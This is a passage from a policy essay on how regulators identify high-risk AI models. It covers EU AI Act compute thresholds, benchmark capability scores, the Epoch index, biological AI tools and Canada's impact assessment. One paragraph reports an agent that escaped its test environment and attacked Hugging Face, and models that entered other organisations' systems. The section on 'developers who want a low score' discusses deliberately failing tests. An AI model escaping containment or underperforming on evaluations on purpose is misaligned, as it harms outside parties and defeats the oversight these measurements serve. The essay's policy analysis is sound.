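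| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

If the median is right, 27 models will each have been trained with more than 100 times the EU threshold's compute by the end of 2028. The provider of a model that only just crosses the threshold would still have to notify the Commission and prove that the model does not belong in the class.

The forecasters tested the method on 2020–2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% ranges. This is a weak test because they had built the method using data from those years. The forecast for the end of 2024 is better evidence because they had left that year's data out of the fit, except for the size of the largest model. The median forecast was 23 models, close to the 24 that Epoch AI had found.

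Later counts are harder to compare. CSIS's figures for May 2026 come to about 18 models above 10^25, well below the forecast for the end of 2025. Many developers no longer publish their compute, which may explain much of the gap. But Epoch AI had already counted about 30 such models by April 2025, so the two counts are probably also based on different standards of evidence.

The number of models the law covers could also be lower or higher than the forecast. Some of the forecast models will never be on sale in Europe, and others may generate only images or video and so might not count as general-purpose. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The number could be higher because the forecasters' database includes only notable models, and because companies that substantially modify someone else's model may take on duties of their own.

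### A threshold that moves with the largest model

The same forecasters examined an alternative that would keep the number of covered models stable. At the start of each period, say every three months, a regulator would look up the largest existing training run. The rule would then cover any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. In the forecast, this covers a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with 90% ranges from 6 to 35. Raising the cutoff to about a third of the largest run gives 6 to 8 models a year, and lowering it to about 1/32 gives 20 to 24.

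A moving threshold would select about as many models as Erben and colleagues recommend, and it would match the Act's definition better than a fixed number does. The regulator would set the reference point in advance, so developers would know the limit before training, unlike under a rule based on each year's final ranking.

However, one company could raise the threshold for everyone. If the largest training run so far used 5 × 10^26 operations, the rule would cover new models above 5 × 10^25. Once a developer trained a model with 5 × 10^27, the threshold for the next period would rise to 5 × 10^26, and a competitor could release a model almost as large as the previous record holder without being covered. That model could help an attacker just as much as it could have three months earlier. A moving threshold suits a law meant to give early warning of new abilities, but it works poorly in a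 law against known dangers because it stops covering them as they become cheaper to reproduce.

### The review of the threshold

Most of the AI Act can change only through the full legislative process, but the Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold on its own. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with advances in the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it.

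Political pressure has mostly been for raising the threshold. In July 2025, France and Germany were seeking a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported a revision. By February 2026, the Commission had made the review one of its priorities for the year, according to an internal note reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). As of April, it had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

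The same internal note lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk, though it was unclear whether this meant a delay beyond 2026. That decision fits poorly with raising the compute threshold to 10^26, which would make clear criteria more important. At that threshold, the presumption would no longer cover a model like GLM-5.3, even if its true training compute were several times the estimate. The Commission would have to find such models and judge them under Annex XIII.

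### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. By then the scientific panel, whose alerts can start a designation, had 60 members and had held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

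Some of the Commission's requests concerned safety, security and outside testing. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission did not name the recipients. If the answers are inadequate, it can test a model itself.

The requests followed incidents that summer. In July an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) reports that by November the Commission had sent both companies further questions. In an open letter, several civil society groups asked the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims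 about compute and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published the list or announced that it has designated any model under Annex XIII. Without the list, outsiders can't tell which models providers have notified to the Commission or whether it has accepted any rebuttals. Until there is a first designation, it is also unclear how much weight officials will give to a model's test results or number of users.

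## The capability score proposed for the EU AI Act

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models but gives no method for making the comparison. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) proposes combining a model's results on standard tests (benchmarks) into a single capability score and comparing it with the score of a reference model chosen by the regulator. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study as outside advice, not as policy.

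To show that the method could work, they ran four benchmarks on 33 models:

- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with ten options each;
- GPQA-diamond, science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour;
- MATH-level-5, the hardest of five levels in a set of mathematics problems;
- HumanEval, short programming tasks.

### How to calculate the score

The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method for summarising several related measurements in fewer numbers. With only two tests, each model could be plotted as a dot on a chart, with its mathematics result along the bottom and its science result up the side. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the other, so the dots would form a long cloud that slopes upwards. The first principal component is the line through the cloud along its longest direction. A model's position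 on that line captures as much of the difference between models as a single number can. With four tests, the calculation is the same but in four dimensions.

For each test, Hobbhahn and colleagues first subtracted the average result and divided by the spread of the results, so that tests with widely scattered results would not dominate. After finding the first component, they simplified the calculation to one line:

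score = 1.98 × HumanEval + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond − 5.25

Each result is a fraction between 0 and 1, and a model with average results on all four tests scores 0. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, got 88.4% on HumanEval, 66.2% on MATH-level-5, 76.3% on MMLU-Pro and 55.1% on GPQA-diamond:

1.98 × 0.884 + 2.30 × 0.662 + 2.60 × 0.763 + 3.27 × 0.551 − 5.25 ≈ 1.81

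The study gives 1.83, which differs from the printed formula's result because the printed weights are rounded. For illustration, it sets the cut-off at 0.99, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and nine of the 33 models reach it, including GPT-4o. The printed formula gives GPT-4o only 0.98, which would put it below the cut-off, so a legal version of the formula would need more decimal places.

The first component accounts for 69% of the variation in the results and the second for 18%. A single score therefore discards almost a third of the variation, including some of what makes a model unusually good at one kind of task. The four tests have almost equal weight once their results are on the same scale. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a simpler version in which each test gets a weight of a quarter, or the regulator sets the weights. A plain average with GPT-4o as the cut-off selects the same nine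 models, so the statistical method adds little in this case. The weights also don't measure danger, because they are based only on how the models' results differ.

### Where compute and the score disagree

Some developers have published the parameter and token counts needed to estimate training compute at six operations per parameter per token. DeepSeek reports 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for DeepSeek-V3. Alibaba reports 72 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5-72B. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The compute estimate for Llama 3.1 405B is in the first section.

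| Model | Estimated training compute | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.8 × 10^24 | 1.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | −0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.83 |

The EU's compute threshold and the illustrative score cut-off sort these four models as follows.

| | Score of at least 0.99 | Score below 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| **Above 10^25 operations** | None of the four | Llama 3.1 405B |
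| **Below 10^25 operations** | DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.1 70B |

GPT-4o may well belong in the empty cell, but OpenAI has not published its training compute. Most of the small models in the study would fall in the same cell as Llama 3.1 70B. The compute estimates leave out later training. To pass the threshold with later training included, Qwen2.5-72B would need 29% more compute than estimated, and DeepSeek-V3 would need more than three times its estimate.

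The two rules classify three of the four models in the table differently. Deciding which rule is right would require evidence about the harm each model has done or could do, and neither measure includes any.

Llama 3.1 405B did slightly better than Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU-Pro and HumanEval. Qwen2.5-72B's overall lead comes entirely from GPQA-diamond, where it was 9 percentage points ahead, and MATH-level-5, where it was 15 ahead. It may reason better, or its training may have prepared it better for tests of this kind.

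The results also depend on the choice of reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o arbitrarily and thought that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. Neither is among the 33 models, but an early version of o1 scored 2.79. If that score were the cut-off, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B would fall below both it and the compute threshold, and the two rules would disagree only about Llama 3.1 405B.

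### Errors in the test results

DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from V3, scored −2.66, the third-lowest result in the study. It kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer, so it got only 7% on GPQA-diamond. A regulator who relied on this score would have ranked one of the strongest open-weight models of early 2025 below Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. Too tight a limit on output can penalise any model that reasons at length, so the error could be systematic. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, got 80% on HumanEval but less than 3% on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-diamond, perhaps for the same reason.

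Other results are hard to believe, such as the 73.3% that Llama 2 7B supposedly got on MATH-level-5, slightly more than the early version of o1. Hobbhahn and colleagues filled a few gaps in the data with statistical estimates, which may explain this score. They call the exercise a proof of concept with many known failures and say that a real version would need to be much more rigorous.

They also tested how much the ranking changed when they disturbed the data, using Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings. Tau equals 1 if every pair of models stays in the same order, and it falls as pairs swap places.

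- Adding random errors of about 2.5 percentage points to every result gave 0.97, which means that 9 of the 528 pairs swapped. Errors of about 5 points gave 0.91, or 23 pairs.
- Leaving out one benchmark gave 0.91 to 0.93, and leaving out two gave 0.80 to 0.88.
- Leaving out 20 of the 33 models gave 0.98 on average, and leaving out 30 gave 0.81.

Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes. But high agreement is easy to achieve when the models range from Llama 2 to OpenAI's o3-mini, because small errors will rarely put such different models in the wrong order. A regulator needs to know whether errors would move models near the cut-off across it. Independent errors of 2.5 points on each test shift the total by about 0.13. If the cut-off stayed at 0.99, they would put Mistral Large, which scored 0.94, above it about a third of the time and Qwen2.5-72B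 below it about a fifth of the time. The study describes errors of this size as large, so careful testing should produce smaller ones, but some models will always score too close to the cut-off to classify reliably.

### Testing in stages

To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues would test models in three stages, with percentages that they offer only as examples.

1. Run MMLU-Pro, and exclude the model if it gets less than 65%.
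2. Run GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with minimum results of 40% and 45%.
3. Run the remaining benchmarks and calculate the score.

The last stage would include two benchmarks that the demonstration left out, in which a model uses software tools to work on longer tasks. The model must repair faults in real software for SWE-bench Verified and carry out machine-learning projects for MLE-bench. Both benchmarks are expensive to run, so the study recommends using only part of each.

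Testing in stages changes the rule as well as the cost of testing, because a model that fails an early stage is excluded regardless of how it would have scored on the others. If o3-mini, the top scorer, had scored 64% on MMLU-Pro instead of 79%, the first stage would have excluded it, even though its total would have fallen only from 3.11 to 2.71, still far above the cut-off.

### Developers who want a low score

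A developer that wants to avoid the extra duties could train its model to fail certain tests, or run the tests in a way that does not bring out the model's full ability. The stages make this easier. To get DeepSeek-V3 below 0.99 by weakening one result, its developer would have to lower the GPQA-diamond result by about 26 percentage points, but lowering the MMLU-Pro result by 12 points would be enough to fail the first stage.

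Hobbhahn and colleagues propose several safeguards:

- Developers may not train on the test questions, whether to raise the score or to lower it. Statistical analysis or whistleblowers could expose those who do.
- The regulator fixes the procedure. On the four question-and-answer tests the model reasons step by step without seeing worked examples, and all but MMLU-Pro use the average of three runs.
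- If the regulator gets a substantially better result with the methods the developer says it used, the regulator's result counts.
- The regulator can keep some test questions secret.

They also expect reputation to discourage cheating, because customers use the same results to judge how good a model is. This argument is more convincing for tests that companies advertise than for old tests that customers no longer look at. Tests with software tools are harder to police, since the results depend on how well the developer sets up the tools.

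Keeping the test questions secret makes it harder to cheat by raising or lowering a model's score, but it also prevents developers from checking for themselves whether the law covers their model. Publishing the questions lets developers check, but the questions can then leak into training data. One compromise in the study is for the regulator to run an online service that tests models without revealing the questions.

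### Updates every six months

The regulator would review the benchmarks, the cut-off and the testing instructions every six months, perhaps with a group of experts. It would drop a benchmark once the three best models were within one percentage point of the maximum. As a rough guide, a replacement should cost no more than $1,000 to run and take one skilled person no more than three days. The new cut-off would fall between the weakest of the "most advanced" models and the strongest of the rest.

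Like a moving compute threshold, the capability score fits the Act's definition but can release a model from the Act's extra obligations while it is as dangerous as before. The score is also available too late to replace the early notice that a compute threshold provides, but it could help correct the compute presumption. A provider could cite a low score to contest the presumption, and the Commission could cite a high score to designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations.

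### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The four benchmarks can no longer separate the leading models. Hobbhahn and colleagues suspected in May 2025 that HumanEval was too easy. In January 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro from its index, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* reports that models have also passed human baselines on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics, and that the best result on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. A model with perfect results on all four benchmarks would score only 4.90, and o3-mini had already reached 3.11 by February 2025.

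The closest current equivalent is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some of its staff were co-authors. The index ranks Google DeepMind's models along with others, but Epoch AI runs it independently.

The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. If one model took only old tests and another only new ones, models that took both kinds link the two. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected result on a benchmark:

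expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. For example, the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model with a capability of 150 should score 72%. On WeirdML, which has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, the same model should score 59%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the benchmark results, and gives each model a range that should contain its true capability with 90% probability. To be included, a model needs at least four results between 10% and 90%. The scale is arbitrary and is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

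Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and a score of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra joined Fable 5.2 at the top later in November. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A regulator could therefore cover models up to about a year behind the leader by including every model within 14 points of its score.

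Such a cut-off would need stable scores. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Lee gave it a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, while its November score was 169. At the current pace, that three-point difference equals about eleven weeks of progress. Epoch AI warns that a model's score can change without any new results for that model, because new data on other models and benchmarks change the whole calculation. Epoch AI also adopted a new statistical method in the autumn, but this moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

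The new method can't handle a perfect result, so Epoch AI replaces 100% with 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the index is sensitive to this choice. This may be because, on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, an expected result of 99% implies a capability 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% implies 33 points.

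### Does one number describe ability?

The ADeLe Team, researchers who promote a rival method, argue that scores of this kind are unstable because they depend on which models and tests are in the sample. The analysis can't detect an ability that every model has, such as understanding a simple paragraph, or one that no model has, because the models' results hardly differ. As models improve, abilities can therefore appear in the analysis or drop out of it. Earlier studies of language models found one, two or three underlying abilities, depending on the data. Human intelligence tests are less affected because the population changes slowly and psychologists spent decades making the tests diverse.

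Epoch AI defends using a single number on the grounds that benchmarks mostly rank models in a similar order. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.79 between tests of the same kind and 0.68 between tests of different kinds. This is good evidence for a broad general ability, but models can still have quite uneven strengths. GPT-6 Astra led the overall index at its release, while the older Claude Fable 5.1 was three points ahead of it in software engineering. Epoch AI also accepts that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

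The rival method starts with 18 abilities defined in advance, such as logical reasoning and attention, and rates how much of each ability every test question demands. A model's level for an ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, so it does not depend on which other models took the test. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, who helped to develop the method, used it in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (2025) to study which models should count as general-purpose. GPT-4o averaged 3.90 and Llama 3.1 405B averaged 3.73, the same order as in the capability score. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored higher, at 4.13, with only 14 billion parameters. Different ways of averaging usually changed a model's result by less than 0.1, so the choice of cut-off affected the classification much more. A fixed scale would prevent scores from drifting when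 other models change, but officials would still have to choose the cut-off.

### Safety benchmarks as a second trigger

None of the four benchmarks in the proposed score tests whether a model can help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network. In a companion report, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, one of the score's designers points out that high capability is not the same as high risk (Vanschoren, 2025). A model behind the frontier may still help with a cyberattack, and a very capable one may refuse to help.

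Vanschoren proposes two triggers for classifying a model as a systemic risk: general capability and harmful behaviour on safety benchmarks. The wording leaves unclear whether a model must meet both. If it must, the safety benchmarks could only exclude models that the capability trigger would otherwise include. But Vanschoren also wants the benchmarks to catch models with modest general abilities, which is possible only if either trigger is enough. The Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, however, so the safety trigger might not have a firm legal basis on its own.

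The tests would again come in stages. Every general-purpose model would take the capability tests and some inexpensive checks for harmful manipulation and loss of control. Only models above a minimum capability, or intended for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, would take tests for specific dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. This would save money, but a generally weak model with extensive knowledge of dangerous viruses could go untested on biology unless someone had already identified it as high-risk.

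Safety benchmarks are also less mature than capability benchmarks. One survey that Vanschoren cites covers 144 sets of safety tests, but many are very narrow, and many use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Tests for hacking are fairly advanced, while those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons, tests whether models resist hazardous requests in 12 categories and keeps some of its prompts secret to prevent cheating. Many models fail its tests more than 10% of the time.

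A good result on such a test may depend on safeguards that stop a model from using an ability it has. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so a regulator would also have to test it without them. Vanschoren also recommends that human experts try to provoke harmful behaviour, because a fixed set of questions can miss dangers that nobody anticipated.

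## Biological AI tools: a lower compute threshold and a risk index

The tests behind a capability score don't work on many specialist biology models, because these models process the strings of letters that scientists use to record DNA and proteins, not human language. They are also trained with far too little compute to reach a general compute threshold. To identify the dangerous ones, governments and researchers have tried a compute threshold a thousand times lower and an index based on what each tool can do and how easily people can get it.

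### What the tools do and where their abilities come from

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules whose order, or sequence, largely determines the protein's shape and function. Some biological AI tools predict a protein's shape from its sequence. Others propose new proteins for a given job, such as blocking a disease, or predict how a mutation would change a virus. Vaccine designers need to know which mutations might let a virus escape immunity, but the same prediction could help someone make a virus more dangerous.

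According to Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, chatbots mainly increase the number of people who could attempt an attack, while some biological tools could also increase the harm the worst attack would do.

Compute is a poor guide to which tools those are. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 survey of 1,196 models, concludes that the supply and quality of data limit progress more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for misuse. An earlier Epoch AI study found that protein models had benefited greatly from scale. But more compute can't supply laboratory measurements that are missing from the training data.

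Which organisms the data describe also matters. About 2% of the entries in UniProtKB, a large public protein database, come from viruses. Training a model evenly on the whole database with 10^23 operations would use about 2 × 10^21 of them on viral proteins. Training a model only on viral proteins with 5 × 10^21 operations would use more than twice as many on those proteins, with a twentieth of the total compute.

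Some developers therefore leave data on dangerous organisms out of training. Evo 2, a large DNA model, and the downloadable version of ESM3, a protein model, were trained without certain viral sequences. How well this works is uncertain. Living things share ancestors, so a model may learn something about viruses from other organisms. If it does, withholding viral data alone may achieve little, as *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* points out. Epoch AI adds that people who have a copy of the model can restore a missing ability by training it further.

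### The 10^23 threshold in Executive Order 14110

The executive order's lower reporting limit, 10^23 operations, applied to models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* identified one model above the lower limit, xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model with 100 billion parameters that trained on a trillion tokens:

6 × 100 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

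More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the limit. Two larger models, ESM3 and Evo 2, came out later. Hopkins gives 2.25 × 10^24 operations for Evo 2 and describes it as double the size of the largest ESM3. "Size" must refer to compute, because the largest ESM3 has more parameters than Evo 2. That puts ESM3's training compute at about 1.1 × 10^24 operations.

| Model | Training compute | Position under the order |
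|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | 2.25 × 10^24 | Above the limit, but released a month after the order's revocation |
| ESM3, largest version | About 1.1 × 10^24 | Above the limit, released in June 2024 while the order was in force |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10^23 | Above the limit, but trained in China before the order |
| Galactica-120B | Over 10^23 | Probably exempt, because biology made up only a minority of its data |
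| ESM3, downloadable version | About 6.5 × 10^21 | Below the limit |

The order would have missed the only version of ESM3 that anyone can copy, though the compute figure for that version is an estimate. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) report that it has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens, which implies 6.5 × 10^21 operations by the usual formula. They also give a figure of 1.07 × 10^24 operations for it, but that figure matches the largest version. The order covered the largest version, which people can use only through an online service that filters requests and lets the developer supervise use.

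The word "primarily" left another gap. Epoch AI calculated that a model trained with 10^25 operations could train on all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences and still have mostly text in its training data. The general threshold of 10^26 would then apply, so the order would not cover the model, although it might match or outperform smaller models that were covered. The duty also applied only to companies, while universities produce most published biological models.

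Lowering the limit enough to cover every tool would not have solved the problem, because the limit would then have applied to a great deal of routine academic work. The biological models for which Epoch AI has compute figures used from about 10^17 to 10^24 operations, and an A100 processor at its full rated speed performs 10^17 operations in under six minutes. Waiting for the tools to grow past the limit would not have worked well either. Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* reports that training compute in the field rose quickly from 2017 to 2021 and more slowly afterwards.

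### The same number in the European guidelines

The European Commission also uses a threshold of 10^23 operations, but to help decide which models count as general-purpose. Under its guidelines, a model normally qualifies if it exceeds that figure and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The second condition excludes protein models of any size. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the AI Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3, because only a general-purpose model can enter the systemic-risk class.

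Two passages in the Act give some support to a broader reading. One recital says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data in the usual way, should count as general. Annex XIII also lists biological sequences among the kinds of input the Commission should consider. Neither passage is conclusive. Annex XIII, for example, could refer to a chatbot that also reads DNA.

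Qureshi and colleagues suggest several remedies. The Commission could drop the language condition from its guidelines without anyone else's consent. That would cover the largest ESM3, but if the lower compute estimate is right, the downloadable version would still be below 10^23. The guidelines are not binding and call for case-by-case assessment, so the Commission could instead treat ESM3 as general-purpose and then designate it. Amending the Act to let the Commission designate a specialist model directly would be more secure, but it would require the full legislative process.

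### The Global Risk Index

In 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, and RAND Europe published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which does not use compute as a factor. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes how the team

1. defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the planning of experiments;
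2. found 1,131 tools by searching the literature and asking experts;
3. shortlisted 367 that might be at the frontier, then chose 57 to represent different tasks, designs and abilities;
4. assessed each of the 57 on two factors, its misuse-relevant capabilities and its maturity and availability;
5. combined the results into a composite score with three levels.

The team rated 13 of the 57 tools Red, the level at which it recommends action. Another 15 were Amber, which calls for a case-by-case follow-up, and 29 needed no immediate action. Protein engineering had the most Red tools, according to *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026). Red tools made up 23% of the sample, but the team chose the sample from the most advanced tools, so the share among all biological tools is probably much lower.

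Zakaria's presentation gives neither the formula for the composite score nor the method for combining experts' judgements when they disagreed, either of which could change the results. For example, a tool might have very dangerous abilities but a developer who lets nobody else use it. Using the higher of its capability and availability scores would put it in the top group, while multiplying the two would give it a low score until someone leaked it.

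Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source. This is weaker evidence than it seems that dangerous tools are especially open, because availability itself raises a tool's score. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, provides more informative evidence. It reports no correlation between the tools' misuse-relevant capabilities and their accessibility, so developers of the more dangerous tools were apparently no more likely to restrict them.

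Safeguards are rare across the field. In Epoch AI's 2026 survey, 95% of leading language models had documented safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models. About one in five models was adapted from an existing one, so a single open release can lead to many new tools. But restricting open access would make it harder for university laboratories to check and build on each other's work.

### Would a ranking by compute give the same answer?

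Nobody outside the project can compare the two rankings directly, because the index does not name its 57 tools, but the available evidence suggests that the rankings would differ considerably. Most models in Epoch AI's survey have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. A model with 1 billion parameters would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach the executive order's limit of 10^23 operations, 17 times as many as xTrimoPGLM-100B used. Most of the Red tools are therefore probably below that limit, unless they are much larger than typical models.

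That would not prove the index right. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* describes compute as a strong predictor of chatbots' abilities but treats its link to the abilities of biological tools as an open question. RAND and CLTR could test that link by publishing the correlation between their scores and training compute, without naming any tools.

### Objections to the index

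The index's scores cannot be checked against a record of past harm, as a hurricane scale's can. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin and colleagues reviewed the research on language models and biological tools. They found much of it speculative or limited in its methods, and concluded that the tools then available did not pose an immediate risk. If they are right, a Red grade might show only that a tool is riskier than its peers.

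*Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)* (Smith, Rose and colleagues) defends expert assessments as a feasible alternative to testing every tool directly. The index team also recommends testing the priority tools in more depth. This makes the index an initial filter, so its most serious errors would be leaving dangerous tools off the shortlist. Having two panels score the same tools separately would show how much the grades depend on the choice of experts, though both panels could make the same mistake.

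A public ranking could also lead malicious people to the most hazardous tools. Manlangit and colleagues think this is why the index withholds the names. But without the names, other researchers can't check the grades, and customers or funders can't press the developers of Red tools to add safeguards. RAND is building a successor that, according to its *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, will show summaries to the public and detailed assessments to trusted government users. Developers will also get a calculator for assessing their own tools, though RAND says it will not serve as a safety certificate.

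The third objection is that an attacker with a design on a computer would still need materials, a laboratory and practical skill to make a weapon. Qureshi and colleagues reply that an attack requires success at every one of a series of steps, so tools that make several steps a little easier can matter. In an invented project with seven independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is 0.8%. If tools raise the chance to 60% at four of the steps, the overall chance doubles to 1.6%. But if one of the other steps has only a 1% chance, the overall chance stays below 0.04% even with the tools. The objection is therefore strong as long as some physical step remains very hard. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, judges that such barriers still matter but are weakening.

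Lack of skill with the tools themselves may become less of a barrier. RAND researchers note that biological tools generally require specialised expertise, but that AI agents could let people without it use them. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of CLTR says he expects scientists to put their questions to agents that run many narrow tools. An index that grades each tool separately could then understate the risk of using several together. Zakaria acknowledges that fixed categories miss such risks.

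### Controls on DNA orders, data and access

The 10^23 reporting limit disappeared with the executive order, and the state laws that followed do not reach specialist tools.

Another control applies later, when someone orders DNA. Manufacturers can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The 2023 executive order required this screening for federally funded research, according to CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*. Another executive order in May 2025 called for a revised screening framework, and the administration's AI Action Plan that July called for replacing voluntary declarations with enforcement. Because screening examines the sequence, it works the same way whether the design came from a large model, a small one or no model at all. However, according to Zakaria, Microsoft researchers found that some AI-generated sequences could pass the screening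 software then in use, which led to work on better detection.

Manlangit and colleagues examined 14 American and four British laws, policies and guidelines in April 2026. They found that none created an enforceable duty when a protein tool produces a design, before anyone makes the material. They did this work at a hackathon without independent legal review, but their finding fits the history of the American order.

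Recent proposals focus on data and access. A RAND report of August 2026 recommends protecting hazardous biological tools and datasets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, proposes matching access to a tool's level of risk and verifying that users have a legitimate purpose, as summarised in its *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*. Such controls work best when applied before a tool is released.

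Hopkins wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to consider training data, generality, autonomy and ability to work with other models, as well as compute and parameters, when choosing which biological models to evaluate. She expects very few to need evaluation at present. Like Annex XIII, her list doesn't assign weights to the factors, so officials would have to decide how to weigh a small model's hazardous training data against its low compute.

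## Points scores: Canada's impact assessment and proposals for AI models

Under Hopkins's list, officials weigh the factors case by case, whereas Canada's federal government fixes the weights in advance. Before a federal body lets software make or support a decision about someone, such as whether to grant a benefit, its staff must fill in a scored questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The score places the project on one of four levels, each with its own duties, and depends mostly on what officials use the software for and what data it handles. A simple statistical model that helps decide who gets a benefit can therefore score higher than a far more capable model that does routine work.

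### How the points become a level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2026), the official guide, divides 65 risk questions among six areas.

| Area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, vulnerable groups, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System | What the system can do and who built it | 9 | 17 |
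| Algorithm | Whether its outputs can be explained, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income, and whether they are reversible | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, bias | 16 | 55 |
| Total | | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover safeguards such as consultation, audit trails and ways to appeal. If a project earns at least 80% of those points, its risk score falls by 15%; otherwise the score stays the same. The level depends on the final score as a percentage of 169.

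The table lists the main duties set by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as of April 2024. The directive has changed since, but expert review and human involvement still increase with the level, according to the 2026 guide.

| Level | Score | Expert review | Final decision | Staff training | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
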